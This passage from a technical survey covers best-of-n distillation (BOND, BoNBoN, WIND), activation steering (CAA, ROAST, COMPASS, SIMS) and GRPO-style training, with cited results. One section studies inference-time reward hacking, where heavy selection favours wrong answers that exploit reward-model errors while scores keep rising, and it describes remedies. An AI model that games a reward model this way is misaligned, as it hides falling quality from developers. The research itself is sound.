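BOND measures the distance between the model in training, π, and the target, p_n, in both directions. Fine-tuning on the winners, as in the M-step of ReST-EM, reduces the forward divergence, KL(p_n ‖ π), but can leave the model spreading its probability too widely. Reinforcement learning reduces the backward divergence, KL(π ‖ p_n), which can make the model collapse onto a few answers. BOND minimises a weighted average of the two, known as the Jeffreys divergence, normally with equal weights. *Variational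 Best-of-N Alignment*, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell published in the same year, has the same target but uses only the backward divergence.

A large n makes this training harder because each winner requires n samples and errors in the estimated rank matter more. Mistaking a rank of 0.95 for 0.90 changes the target probability by a factor of 1.2 when n is 4, but by a factor of 30 when n is 64.

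Sessa and colleagues therefore repeat a small step many times. Taking the best of two samples from a model that already returns the best of two is the same as taking the best of four, and ten rounds of this would give the best of 1,024. In the example, one round of best-of-2 changes the probabilities of the bad, fair and good answers to 0.25, 0.39 and 0.36. A second round gives 0.0625, 0.3471 and 0.5904, as in the table.

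The practical version, J-BOND, does this continuously. It keeps a second copy of the model, called the anchor, which trails behind the one in training. Each step works as follows:

1. For each prompt, the anchor writes two answers and the model in training writes one.
2. The program makes the better of the anchor's two answers more probable, which reduces the forward divergence.
3. The model's own answer earns −ln 16, about −2.77, if it scores below both of the anchor's answers, and 0 otherwise. Together with a penalty for moving away from the anchor, this reward reduces the backward divergence.
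4. The anchor's weights move a small part of the way towards the model's, for example 2 per cent.

The value −ln 16 replaces the logarithm of the rank, which cannot be estimated well from two samples. An answer exactly in the middle of the ranking scores below both anchor answers a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −ln 16 / 4 = ln 0.5, the logarithm of its true rank.

### Experiments with BOND and its use in Gemma

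Sessa and colleagues first tested the components on XSum, a set of news articles to summarise, using a T5 language model and a reward model that checks whether the article supports the summary. With n = 8, the equal mixture brought the model close to the best-of-8 distribution, as measured by both the forward and backward divergences. Training on the forward divergence alone raised the rank of the model's summaries less. In a second test, ordinary BOND with n set to 4, 8 or 16 eventually stopped improving, sooner for smaller n. The repeated version with n = 2 or 4 kept improving and achieved about the same reward as ordinary BOND for a given KL divergence. These tests show that the training can copy its target, but not whether people would prefer the summaries, because the measures all depend on the same reward model.

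In the larger experiments, Sessa and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion weights to be better conversational assistants. For comparison, they also trained Gemma 7B with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, at four strengths of KL penalty. J-BOND reached a higher reward for a given divergence from the starting model than any of the four REINFORCE runs. Moving the anchor gradually gave the same reward with less divergence than replacing it every 50 steps.

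The Gemma 7B models also took standard tests that do not depend on the reward model. Accuracy is in per cent, and each figure comes from the best checkpoint of its method:

| Test | REINFORCE | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.4 | 54.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.6 | 31.2 |
| MATH | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 53.3 | 54.1 |

The difference on GSM8K is large for training aimed at better conversation. But the table compares two trained models with each other, not with the model they started from, so we can't tell from it how much ability J-BOND added or brought out. All the scores are also for single answers, so we can learn little from them about coverage.

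Google used J-BOND for several of its openly available models, including Gemma 1.1 and CodeGemma 1.1. Gemma 3's reinforcement learning phase also used improved versions of BOND and of two weight-averaging methods, WARM and WARP, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which does not describe the improvements. Gemma 3 27B scored 89.0 per cent on MATH, compared with 55.6 per cent for Gemma 2 27B. BOND's share of that gain is unknown, because Gemma 3 also learned from a large teacher model and was rewarded in training for correct mathematical answers and working code.

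### BoNBoN and WIND

Gui and colleagues' method, BoNBoN, uses the worst of the n samples as well as the best. It combines ordinary fine-tuning on the winners with a contrastive loss, which widens the gap between the probabilities of the best and worst answers. The best-of-n formula determines how wide the gap should become. On average, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities should rise by

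(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

which is about 18.1 nats for n = 8. Most contrastive methods leave this strength for developers to tune.

Both parts of the loss are necessary. With the contrastive part alone, a model can make both the best and worst answers less likely, as long as the worst answer's probability falls further. In the experiments, the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. Fine-tuning on the best answers prevents this.

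Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN on dialogue and summarisation with Pythia-2.8b, a small openly available model, training it on the best and worst of eight sampled answers. In dialogue, a BoNBoN model won about 85 per cent of comparisons with the base model, while choosing the best of eight samples from the base model would win 89 per cent. Other contrastive methods could match BoNBoN's win rate, but some nearly doubled the average response length. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect these changes in length, so a small divergence does not guarantee that a model's style has stayed the same. The same reward model chose the training examples and judged the results, so the experiment could not detect whether a model had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

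In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) prove that repeated best-of-n sampling, without any pull back towards the base model, converges to an equilibrium, a distribution that no other can beat more than half the time. In the three-answer example, the model would always give the good answer. Their method, WIND, aims for a similar equilibrium directly by training on two answers per prompt and a judgement of which is better.

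They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds, using 20,000 prompts per round. The final WIND model scored 77.2 per cent on GSM8K and 8.20 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 marks. Their variant of J-BOND scored 76.1 per cent and 7.78, and took longer to run. The differences are small, and the comparison is weak evidence about the version Google used. The J-BOND variant's MT-Bench score fell from 7.86 after the first round to 7.78 after the third, so further optimisation did not always help.

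### When the winner exploits the reward model

Choosing the sample with the highest score also favors samples whose scores are too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The highest-scoring of a few samples is usually a better answer, but drawing many samples makes it more likely that one will be a rare answer that the reward model scores far too high.

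The best-of-n formula shows how sharp the reversal can be. Suppose that 30 per cent of a model's answers are correct and 69 per cent are wrong in ways the reward model recognises. The remaining 1 per cent are wrong but contain something that makes the reward model rank them above everything else. The returned answer would then be, in per cent:

| n | Correct | Recognisably wrong | Wrong but ranked highest |
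|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 69.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 73.4 | 22.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 88.0 | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 36.6 | 0.0 | 63.4 |
| 512 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 99.4 |

The reward model ranks 99 per cent of the answers sensibly. Picking the highest-scoring of n answers nearly triples the model's accuracy at n = 10, but at n = 512 it makes the system almost always wrong. The average score keeps rising as n increases, so a developer watching only the score would not notice the drop in accuracy.

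Gao, Schulman and Hilton established the usual way to study this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Researchers use a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and train a second, "proxy" reward model on its preferences. They then use the proxy to select the best of n samples, and compare the proxy score with the gold score as n increases.

Khalaf and colleagues used this arrangement with 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. They trained small proxy models on between 10,000 and 80,000 preference pairs, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. In several runs the gold score rose and then fell as n increased. They prove that, under mild conditions, average true quality has at most one turning point as n grows. Quality can therefore rise and then fall, improve steadily, decline from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on where the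 reward model makes its errors. Khalaf and colleagues nevertheless describe the rise and fall as inevitable.

The best n is easier to find because the true score has a single turning point. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, uses answers with both proxy and true scores to calculate where the true score peaks. It can also tune soft best-of-n, which picks among the n samples at random but favours those with higher scores. In an artificial test where the proxy misjudged only the top 5 per cent of answers, tuned soft selection raised the average true reward by about 10 per cent over ordinary best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onwards. HedgeTune needs true scores for some answers, and it fails if the people supplying them can also be misled.

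Distillation makes the choice of n harder to reverse, because it trains the degree of selection into the model's weights, whereas someone sampling at run time can draw fewer answers. If each round of training copies best-of-2 exactly, nine rounds are equivalent to n = 512. Sessa and colleagues acknowledge that too large an n eventually causes over-optimisation, so a developer using J-BOND has to decide when to stop, using a measure other than the reward being optimised.

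Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured how accuracy can fall as n grows, using questions with known answers. They sampled responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and selected the best with a reward model trained on human ratings of assistant conversations. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent at n = 512. On BIG-Bench Hard, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent.

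Their remedy, which they call caution, lowers the scores of unusual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers from the language model. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unlike those it trained on, so the size of its error indicates how far to distrust the reward model. The program subtracts a multiple of this error from the score before choosing a winner. Training the network requires prompts but no labels, and Yu and colleagues used only GSM8K prompts. They also tried ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the answer with the smallest prediction error. The table gives the peak accuracy and the accuracy at n = 512, in per cent:

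| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Caution alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

Penalising unusual answers reduced the decline on all three tests. But on the two tests not covered by training, choosing the most typical answer worked better than any method that used the reward model. The reward model was evidently unreliable on mathematics and reasoning, so some of the improvement came from relying on it less. A stronger reward model might make fewer exploitable errors, but the penalty could then also discard a rare correct solution.

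## Adding the difference between right and wrong answers to the activations: ROAST

Unlike rejection-sampling fine-tuning and BOND, activation steering changes a model's activations while it writes, not its weights. A developer records the activations that accompany good and bad answers, subtracts the bad average from the good one, and adds the resulting vector to the activations when the model answers new questions. The vector is the same for every question, so it can't contain the solutions to new problems. If it helps the model solve them, the model probably already had most of what it needed.

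### Contrastive activation addition

The standard method is contrastive activation addition, or CAA, from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. It uses questions with two possible answers, A and B, only one of which shows some behaviour, such as agreeing to be modified. The program gives the model each question twice, once followed by each letter, and records the activations a at that letter in one layer. The steering vector is the average difference over N questions:

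v = (1/N) Σ ( a(question, answer showing the behaviour) − a(question, other answer) )

While the model writes, the program adds m × v at every token after the user's prompt. A positive multiplier m should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one weaken it.

Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat. In the model with 13 billion weights, the average probability of answers that accept correction rose from 0.57 to 0.83 with m = 1 and fell to 0.45 with m = −1. Adding the vector for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, lowered the average probability of sycophantic answers only slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60. Larger multipliers made open-ended text worse.

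In CAA, the model only reads the two answers, which someone else wrote. Its activations may differ when it generates its own answer, which is when the vector has to work.

### Building the vector from the model's own answers

Su, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ROAST*, measured this mismatch in Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights. On 64 GSM8K problems, the average activations for written and self-generated text pointed in clearly different directions in the early and middle layers. ROAST, short for Rollout-based On-distribution Activation Steering Technique, therefore builds the vector from the model's own samples:

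1. Sample 8 or 64 answers, depending on the task, to each of 100 training questions.
2. Sort the answers into right and wrong with a verifier.
3. For each question, average the activations at the final token of the right answers and subtract the same average for the wrong answers.
4. Divide each question's difference by its length, so that all the differences have length 1.
5. Average them over the questions and rescale the result to length 1.
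6. On a new question, add α times this vector to the activations at the first token the model generates.

ROAST divides each question's difference d_q by its length ‖d_q‖, averages the results over the questions, and rescales the average to a vector of length 1. It calculates one such vector for every layer and adds it to the output of that layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately.

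Step 4 gives each question equal weight. For example, if there were only two questions, with differences (10, 0) and (0, 1), their plain average, (5, 0.5), would point almost entirely in the first question's direction, while ROAST's vector would be (0.71, 0.71). In practice, equal weighting raised average accuracy in four of six comparisons, and always changed it by less than one percentage point.

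The model's samples for a question yield a difference only if some are right and some are wrong. ROAST skips questions where no sample is wrong. Where no sample is right, the published algorithm substitutes the reference answer and gives it a separate weight, so the vector draws on an answer the model did not produce. But Su and colleagues write that they used reference answers only to check samples, so it is unclear how much the substitution affected their results.

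Where the program records the activations also matters. On SST2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, a vector recorded at the first token of each answer had no effect, while one recorded at the last token worked best. Yet ROAST adds the vector at the first token. Su and colleagues say the choice of where to add it is underexplored.

### How much ROAST improved accuracy

The table shows the mean and standard deviation of two runs, as percentages. MATH500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions.

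| Model | Test | Unsteered | ROAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 48.9 ± 0.2 | 58.5 ± 5.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | MATH500 | 33.6 ± 0.5 | 36.4 ± 2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 92.6 ± 0.7 | 93.0 ± 0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH500 | 56.1 ± 0.8 | 57.8 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | TruthfulQA | 85.4 ± 0.2 | 86.6 ± 0.2 |
| GLM4-32B | TruthfulQA | 57.4 ± 1.7 | 69.5 ± 3.8 |

Two of the gains are large and the rest are small. The largest GSM8K gain is the least certain. Its standard deviation of 5.6 comes from only two runs, so their scores were about 8 or 11 points apart, depending on which formula Su and colleagues used. Both runs beat the unsteered model, but the improvement could easily be half or one and a half times the reported figure. SADI, an earlier steering method that uses written answers, reached 56.3 per cent on the same test, well within ROAST's spread. CAA reached 48.6 per cent, no better than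 the unsteered model.

An ablation on SST2 gives clearer evidence that the model's own samples help. Qwen3-0.6B scored 78.8 per cent unsteered and 78.5 per cent with a vector from written answers. A vector from its own samples raised accuracy to 82.7 per cent, and normalising that vector raised it to 85.2. The gain from normalising may be partly noise, because doubling the number of samples per question from 64 to 128 brought accuracy back down to 82.7. On MATH500, accuracy was about 2 points higher with the model's own samples than with written answers, a difference similar in size to the standard deviations.

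Su and colleagues warn that results can be sensitive to the strength α. They tuned it separately for each task on a fifth of the evaluation questions and measured accuracy on the rest. ROAST therefore needs a verifier both to build the vector and to set its strength.

The vectors are also specific to their tasks. SST2 and SST5 both involve classifying the sentiment of film reviews, but their vectors have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. If models had a single internal direction for "this answer is right", the two vectors should have been much more similar.

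### A signal that probes can read but steering can't use

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) looked for a correctness direction in a model small enough to search thoroughly. They trained a model with 3 million weights from scratch on ChainSearch, a version of the Countdown numbers puzzle in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target. The model writes out every step and marks each point where it backtracks. With the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, multiplying 6 by 75 leads to a dead end, while 10 × 50 − 75 solves the puzzle. The trained model solved 71 per cent of test puzzles.

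Probes trained on the activations could predict whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC above chance early in the solution and about 0.94 by the end. By then, the text the model has written contains much of the evidence about whether the answer is right. The solutions also came from different puzzles, so the probes may partly be picking up how hard each puzzle is, as with the probe Bulut rebuilt.

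Nwadike and colleagues then made steering vectors in three ways. They used the weights of the probes, the average difference between right and wrong solutions, as in CAA, and a vector trained directly to make a correct final answer more probable. (Reinforcement learning can train such vectors as well.) They chose the settings on separate puzzles and compared the model's answers with and without steering on 256 test puzzles. These are results from steering attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones:

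| Vector | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference (CAA) | 5 | 4 |
| Trained directly | 5 | 3 |
| Probe weights, all heads | 3 | 7 |

No setting in these tests fixed more than five answers. Reversing the vector was not consistently better or worse, and steering before every step mainly broke more answers. The vectors did change how long the model's solutions were and how often it backtracked. With 256 puzzles, the experiment could have missed a gain of two or three points, but not one as large as ROAST's on GSM8K.

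A direction can be easy to read from the activations but useless for controlling the model. A probe with weights w and bias b gives activations a the score w · a + b. Adding αw to the activations raises that score by α‖w‖², regardless of what the rest of the network does. For a small change, the scores of the possible next tokens change by αJw, where J is the matrix that describes how sensitive those scores are to the activations. The probe's accuracy depends on w · a and doesn't constrain Jw. If the later layers are insensitive to the direction, Jw is close to zero, and the model writes the same answer even though the probe's score goes up.

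Even when later layers use the signal, it indicates only that a solution has gone wrong, not how to fix it. In the example, the fix is to multiply 10 by 50, but the next puzzle needs a different move. Steering adds the same vector to both, so it could make a model more inclined to go back, but it can't supply the right multiplication.

Steering along a direction can also disturb computation the model needs. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examined failures in medical question-answering models. Erasing the direction that a probe could read lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, which suggests that the model was using it, but adding a fixed vector along the direction did not correct the errors. The proposed explanation is that the direction is entangled with the computation needed for the task. The paper also cites work on clinical triage in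 which probes detected hazards with an AUROC of 0.98, but four kinds of intervention failed to make use of that signal.

The ChainSearch result does not directly contradict ROAST's, because the experiments differ. The puzzle model is about 200 times smaller than Qwen3-0.6B and has learned only one task. It always writes out its working, so it may have no better approach for steering to bring out. Its average-difference vectors compare different puzzles, whereas ROAST compares answers to the same question.

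ROAST also intervenes in a different place, steering the MLPs in every layer together. In an ablation on GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B scored 59.9 per cent when Su and colleagues steered the MLPs and 48.3 per cent when they steered the attention outputs. Nwadike and colleagues tested MLPs too, but concentrated on attention heads because the directions there were the most stable. Applying ROAST's full procedure to the puzzle model would help show which of these differences matter.

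### COMPASS and the value of showing working

In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) obtained large gains by steering attention heads. They gave models one attempt at each mathematics question, with a prompt that demanded a direct answer. For each head, they recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, then subtracted the average for questions the model got wrong from the average for those it got right. The two averages come from different questions, so the resulting direction could largely reflect how hard a question is.

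The difference was readable in most heads, but steering the most readable ones did harm. Inference-time intervention, an earlier method that selects heads in this way, cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500 from just over 40 per cent to 23.6 per cent. COMPASS instead selects heads by their expected effect on the first word of the answer. Each head gets the score

s = Δp · U O (σθ),

where θ is the head's direction, scaled to length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction. The matrix O carries the head's output into the rest of the network, and U converts the result into a score for each token. Δp is the difference between how often each token begins a correct answer and how often it begins a wrong one. The program steers the eight heads with the highest scores within a few of the last layers.

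Dutta and colleagues found that correct answers tended to begin with "To", as in "To find the total", and wrong ones with a dollar sign. COMPASS therefore favours heads that make the model start explaining. The prompt told Qwen3-4B not to show any working, but the steered model did so anyway, and its average GSM8K answer grew from 68 to 138 tokens. Accuracy on GSM8K, in per cent, was:

| Model | Direct answer | COMPASS | Prompt asking for step-by-step working |
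|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8 | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.2 | 89.8 | 92.3 |
| Gemma4-12B | 49.4 | 88.0 | 96.1 |

In one problem, half of Mary's 30 sheep give 1 kg of milk a day and the other half give 2 kg. When the prompt asked for only the answer, Llama-3.1-8B gave 15 kg. With steering, it worked out the milk from each half, added the two amounts and got 45 kg. The vector contains nothing about sheep or milk, and asking for the steps would also have worked. The vector elicited a useful habit that the prompt had suppressed.

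The gain from COMPASS depends on both the choice of heads and the direction. On MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.8 per cent unsteered, 45.0 with COMPASS, 41.1 with randomly chosen heads and 39.7 with a random direction. In a test on GSM8K, reversing the direction cut the model's accuracy from 65.0 per cent unsteered to 46.8 per cent.

These controls do not show that the direction represents correctness itself. In one comparison, Dutta and colleagues pushed Llama's activations 15.7 standard deviations along it and Qwen3-4B's 25.5, far beyond the range in which correctly and incorrectly answered questions differ. The vector therefore seems to trigger writing out the solution more than it makes the model's state resemble one that precedes a correct answer.

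ROAST's gains may have another cause. In one of Su and colleagues' GSM8K examples, the unsteered model already wrote out its steps, but it counted the loss of ten $20 bills as $10. The steered model subtracted $200 and solved the problem.

If steering mainly brings out a habit of careful working, models that already have that habit should gain little. In *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three models that reason at length before every answer. CAA vectors made from the models' own right and wrong solutions raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.9 points on GSM8K and by 0 to 0.6 points on MATH500. Choosing solutions based on how the final answer drew on the reasoning increased the gain to as much as 2.6 points. The models scored at least 85 per cent on both tests without steering, so the small gains may also be partly due to a lack of room for improvement.

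### SIMS: ranking answers without a verifier

ROAST and COMPASS both require answers labelled right or wrong. *Self-Improving Model Steering* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a ranking of answers instead. Its method, SIMS, samples several answers to each prompt, contrasts the activations for preferred and rejected answers, and learns to shift the rejected set towards the preferred one. It then samples from the steered model and repeats the process. The shift is a learned rotation, which is more flexible than adding a fixed vector.

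In the main version, a separate reward model called PairRM ranks the answers. Only the SIMS-PR variant has the model rank its own answers from best to worst.

Zhu and colleagues measured the results with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4o chooses between a model's answers and those of GPT-4 Turbo. They limited most answers to 128 tokens. Llama-3-8B's win rate, adjusted for length, was 2.9 per cent without steering and 20.1 per cent after three rounds of SIMS. Ordinary steering with an existing set of ranked answers reached 18.4 per cent. SIMS-PR peaked at 20.4 per cent after five rounds, so the model's own rankings worked about as well as the reward model's.

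Much of this improvement depends on the short limit. When Llama-3-8B could write up to 2,048 tokens, it won 20.6 per cent of comparisons without steering, 26.4 per cent with SIMS and 26.9 per cent with SIMS-PR. The gain from SIMS fell from 17 points to 6. Labelling answers as good or bad at random also doubled the score under the short limit, to 6.0 per cent, so some of the effect did not depend on which answers were better.

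SIMS needs a model whose answers vary in quality. With a model of 1 billion weights, all versions scored below 1 per cent. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to short, repetitive answers that offered too little contrast.

AlpacaEval measures which answer a judge prefers, and a judge can prefer a confident mistake. Eight standard tests, most of them with fixed correct answers, measure accuracy better. Llama-3-8B's average on them rose from 59.7 to 62.5 per cent with SIMS-PR. The gain is modest, but the model's own judgement can evidently help somewhat. If a model consistently ranks a false belief above the truth, the same procedure will steer it towards the false belief.

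### Inputs that move the wrong way

Average accuracy can improve even when many answers get worse. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) applied CAA to Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality, and measured how steering changed the gap between the scores of the desired and undesired answers to each question. On average, steering favoured the desired answer, but it made that answer less likely for about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3 per cent in the most reliable dataset to 50 per cent in the least reliable.

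A shift in the wrong direction does not always change the answer, and the experiment covered only one older model and one format. Still, the ChainSearch results show the same mixture in finished answers. Su and colleagues report only accuracy for ROAST. On their 1,056 GSM8K test problems, the average gain for Qwen3-0.6B is about 102 more correct answers. ROAST could have corrected 102 wrong answers and spoiled none, or corrected 250 and spoiled 148, and someone who can't check the answers would not know which to trust.

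Steering was more reliable when the activation differences for individual training questions pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped little along the vector. The wording of the training prompts mattered less. Seven kinds of prompt produced vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.07 but similar average effects.

Braun (2025) extends this work in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and concludes that a single direction is often too simple to represent the behaviour. If different questions require different changes, averaging those changes produces a vector that suits only some of the questions.

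The length of the average vector measures this agreement, but ROAST discards it in the final rescaling. After step 4, every question contributes a vector of length 1, so the average has a length close to 1 if the vectors all point the same way and close to 0 if they cancel out. If 100 vectors pointed in unrelated directions, their average would have a length of about 0.1, and the rescaling would stretch it tenfold. Developers could check the length before rescaling, since a short average could mean that the vector helps on some questions and does harm on others.

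## Learning from successes and failures together: GRPO and self-distillation

ROAST shifts a model's activations using the difference between its right and wrong answers. Training can use the same difference to change the model's weights.

One way is to train on pairs of answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes two answers to the same prompt, one of them marked as better, and widens the gap between their probabilities. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), both answers come from the model. It samples several solutions to each problem, the program pairs correct ones with incorrect ones and trains on the pairs, and the updated model writes the solutions for the next round. For a correct answer y⁺ and an incorrect answer y⁻, the DPO loss is

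−ln σ( β [ ln( π(y⁺ | x) / p(y⁺ | x) ) − ln( π(y⁻ | x) / p(y⁻ | x) ) ] ),

where π is the model in training, p is a fixed reference copy, β is a constant that developers choose, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. As in BoNBoN, an extra term fine-tunes the model on the correct answer, so that training does not make both answers less likely.

### How GRPO works

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares a whole group of answers. It became popular after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1. Each step works as follows:

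1. The current model writes a group of answers to a problem, often 4, 8 or 16.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation).
4. The program raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. The size of the advantage sets the strength of the push.

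Suppose 2 of 8 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages always add up to zero, so the two large positive advantages balance the six smaller negative ones.

Most versions also limit how far training can shift the model. Once a token's probability has changed by a set fraction since the model wrote the answer, typically about 20 per cent, clipping stops an update from pushing it further. Some versions add a KL penalty, but developers often make it very small or leave it out for reasoning tasks.

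If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the eight answers it wrote. With a success rate of 0.2, a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers 83 per cent of the time. At a success rate of 0.01 or 0.99, this falls to 8 per cent. When *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, more than half of the batches had no variation in reward within 100 steps.

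The update has a simple form, which *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) derives. Every answer has a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises its log-probability fastest. For a group of K answers, m right and n wrong, the GRPO update without clipping is

(√(mn) / K) × (average gradient of the right answers − average gradient of the wrong answers).

This subtracts gradients the same way ROAST subtracts activations. DPO's update also uses differences between right and wrong answers, but it weights the pairs differently.

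The factor in front is 0.50 when four of the eight answers are right and 0.33 when one is. Without the division by the standard deviation, it would be mn/K², which is 0.25 and 0.11 in these two cases. The division therefore gives relatively more weight to problems the model rarely solves or rarely fails.

### Training on only the successes or only the failures

If the contrast matters, training on one half of it should work less well. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with RAFT++, which trains only on correct answers. RAFT++ is a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning that draws fresh samples from the current model throughout training and uses GRPO's clipping. They also tested iterated DPO and a version of REINFORCE that gives every correct answer +1 and every wrong one −1, whatever the rest of the group did. The table shows average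 accuracy on three mathematics tests, in per cent:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT++ (successes only) | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| Iterated DPO | 48.8 | not reported |

Using the failures added less than one point. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. By then, the entropy of RAFT++, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, had fallen sharply. Xiong and colleagues think RAFT++ stopped finding new ways to solve problems, and that training on failures makes entropy fall more slowly in GRPO.

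REINFORCE did worse than training on successes alone. When every answer to a problem is wrong, REINFORCE lowers the probability of all of them and has no correct answer to reinforce, whereas GRPO skips the problem. In tests on the LLaMA model, removing these problems improved REINFORCE the most, and dividing by the standard deviation added little. Much of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE therefore seems to come from skipping problems where every answer is wrong.

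Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, also trained a model on failures alone. They drew eight answers to each problem in the MATH training set from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used either the correct or the incorrect ones. The results below are in per cent:

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
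|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, successes at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

A model that never trained on a correct answer scored within a point of GRPO on a single attempt. It also kept the base model's pass@256 on MATH, while training on successes alone lowered it by almost six points. The AIME figures are less reliable at 256 attempts because AIME has only 30 problems, so each problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

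Training on failures helps because of how the softmax redistributes probability. Suppose the next token could be "6" (probability 0.5), which is wrong, "7" (0.4), which is right, or "2" (0.1), which begins a longer solution that is also right. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, penalising a sampled "6" changes the scores of "6", "7" and "2" in the proportions −0.25, +0.20 and +0.05, so the freed probability goes mainly to tokens that were already likely. Rewarding a sampled "7" changes the scores in the proportions −0.20, +0.24 and −0.04, which lowers the score of "2" even though it also leads to a correct solution.

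Training on failures depends on the model's second choices being good, which may explain why Zhu and colleagues got good results from failures while Xiong and colleagues found that all-wrong groups do harm. Zhu and colleagues used Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics, on a fairly easy training set. Xiong and colleagues saw the harm in a weaker LLaMA model on a set that includes olympiad problems, where the model's second choice is often wrong too.

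Zhu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B, which scores 94.5 per cent on MATH in its "thinking" mode, where it reasons at length before answering. They trained it with thinking switched off, so the model already had an ability that training could elicit. Training on failures alone brought it to 94.0 per cent and GRPO to 93.9, but training on successes alone did not improve on the base model, because it reinforced the way of answering that was already dominant.

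### Scoring each token in hindsight

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a 500-token solution goes wrong at token 300, GRPO penalises the 299 correct tokens before it as heavily as the mistake. Only averaging over many samples distinguishes the correct tokens from the mistake.

On-policy self-distillation, which several research groups developed in 2026, assigns a separate score to each token. It uses one model in two roles. The student receives only the question and writes an answer. The teacher is the same network, or a slightly older copy, with extra information in its prompt, such as a correct solution or an error message. The teacher is used only to compute how probable each token of the student's answer is given that information. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so that the student learns to answer as it would with the extra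 information.

In effect, each token has the advantage

ln( teacher's probability / student's probability ).

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request for a function that lists the numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B wrote a correct one-line program that ended the range at n + 1. When the comment "Don't include n" was added to the teacher's prompt, the teacher's probabilities fell sharply at the end of the range and hardly changed elsewhere.

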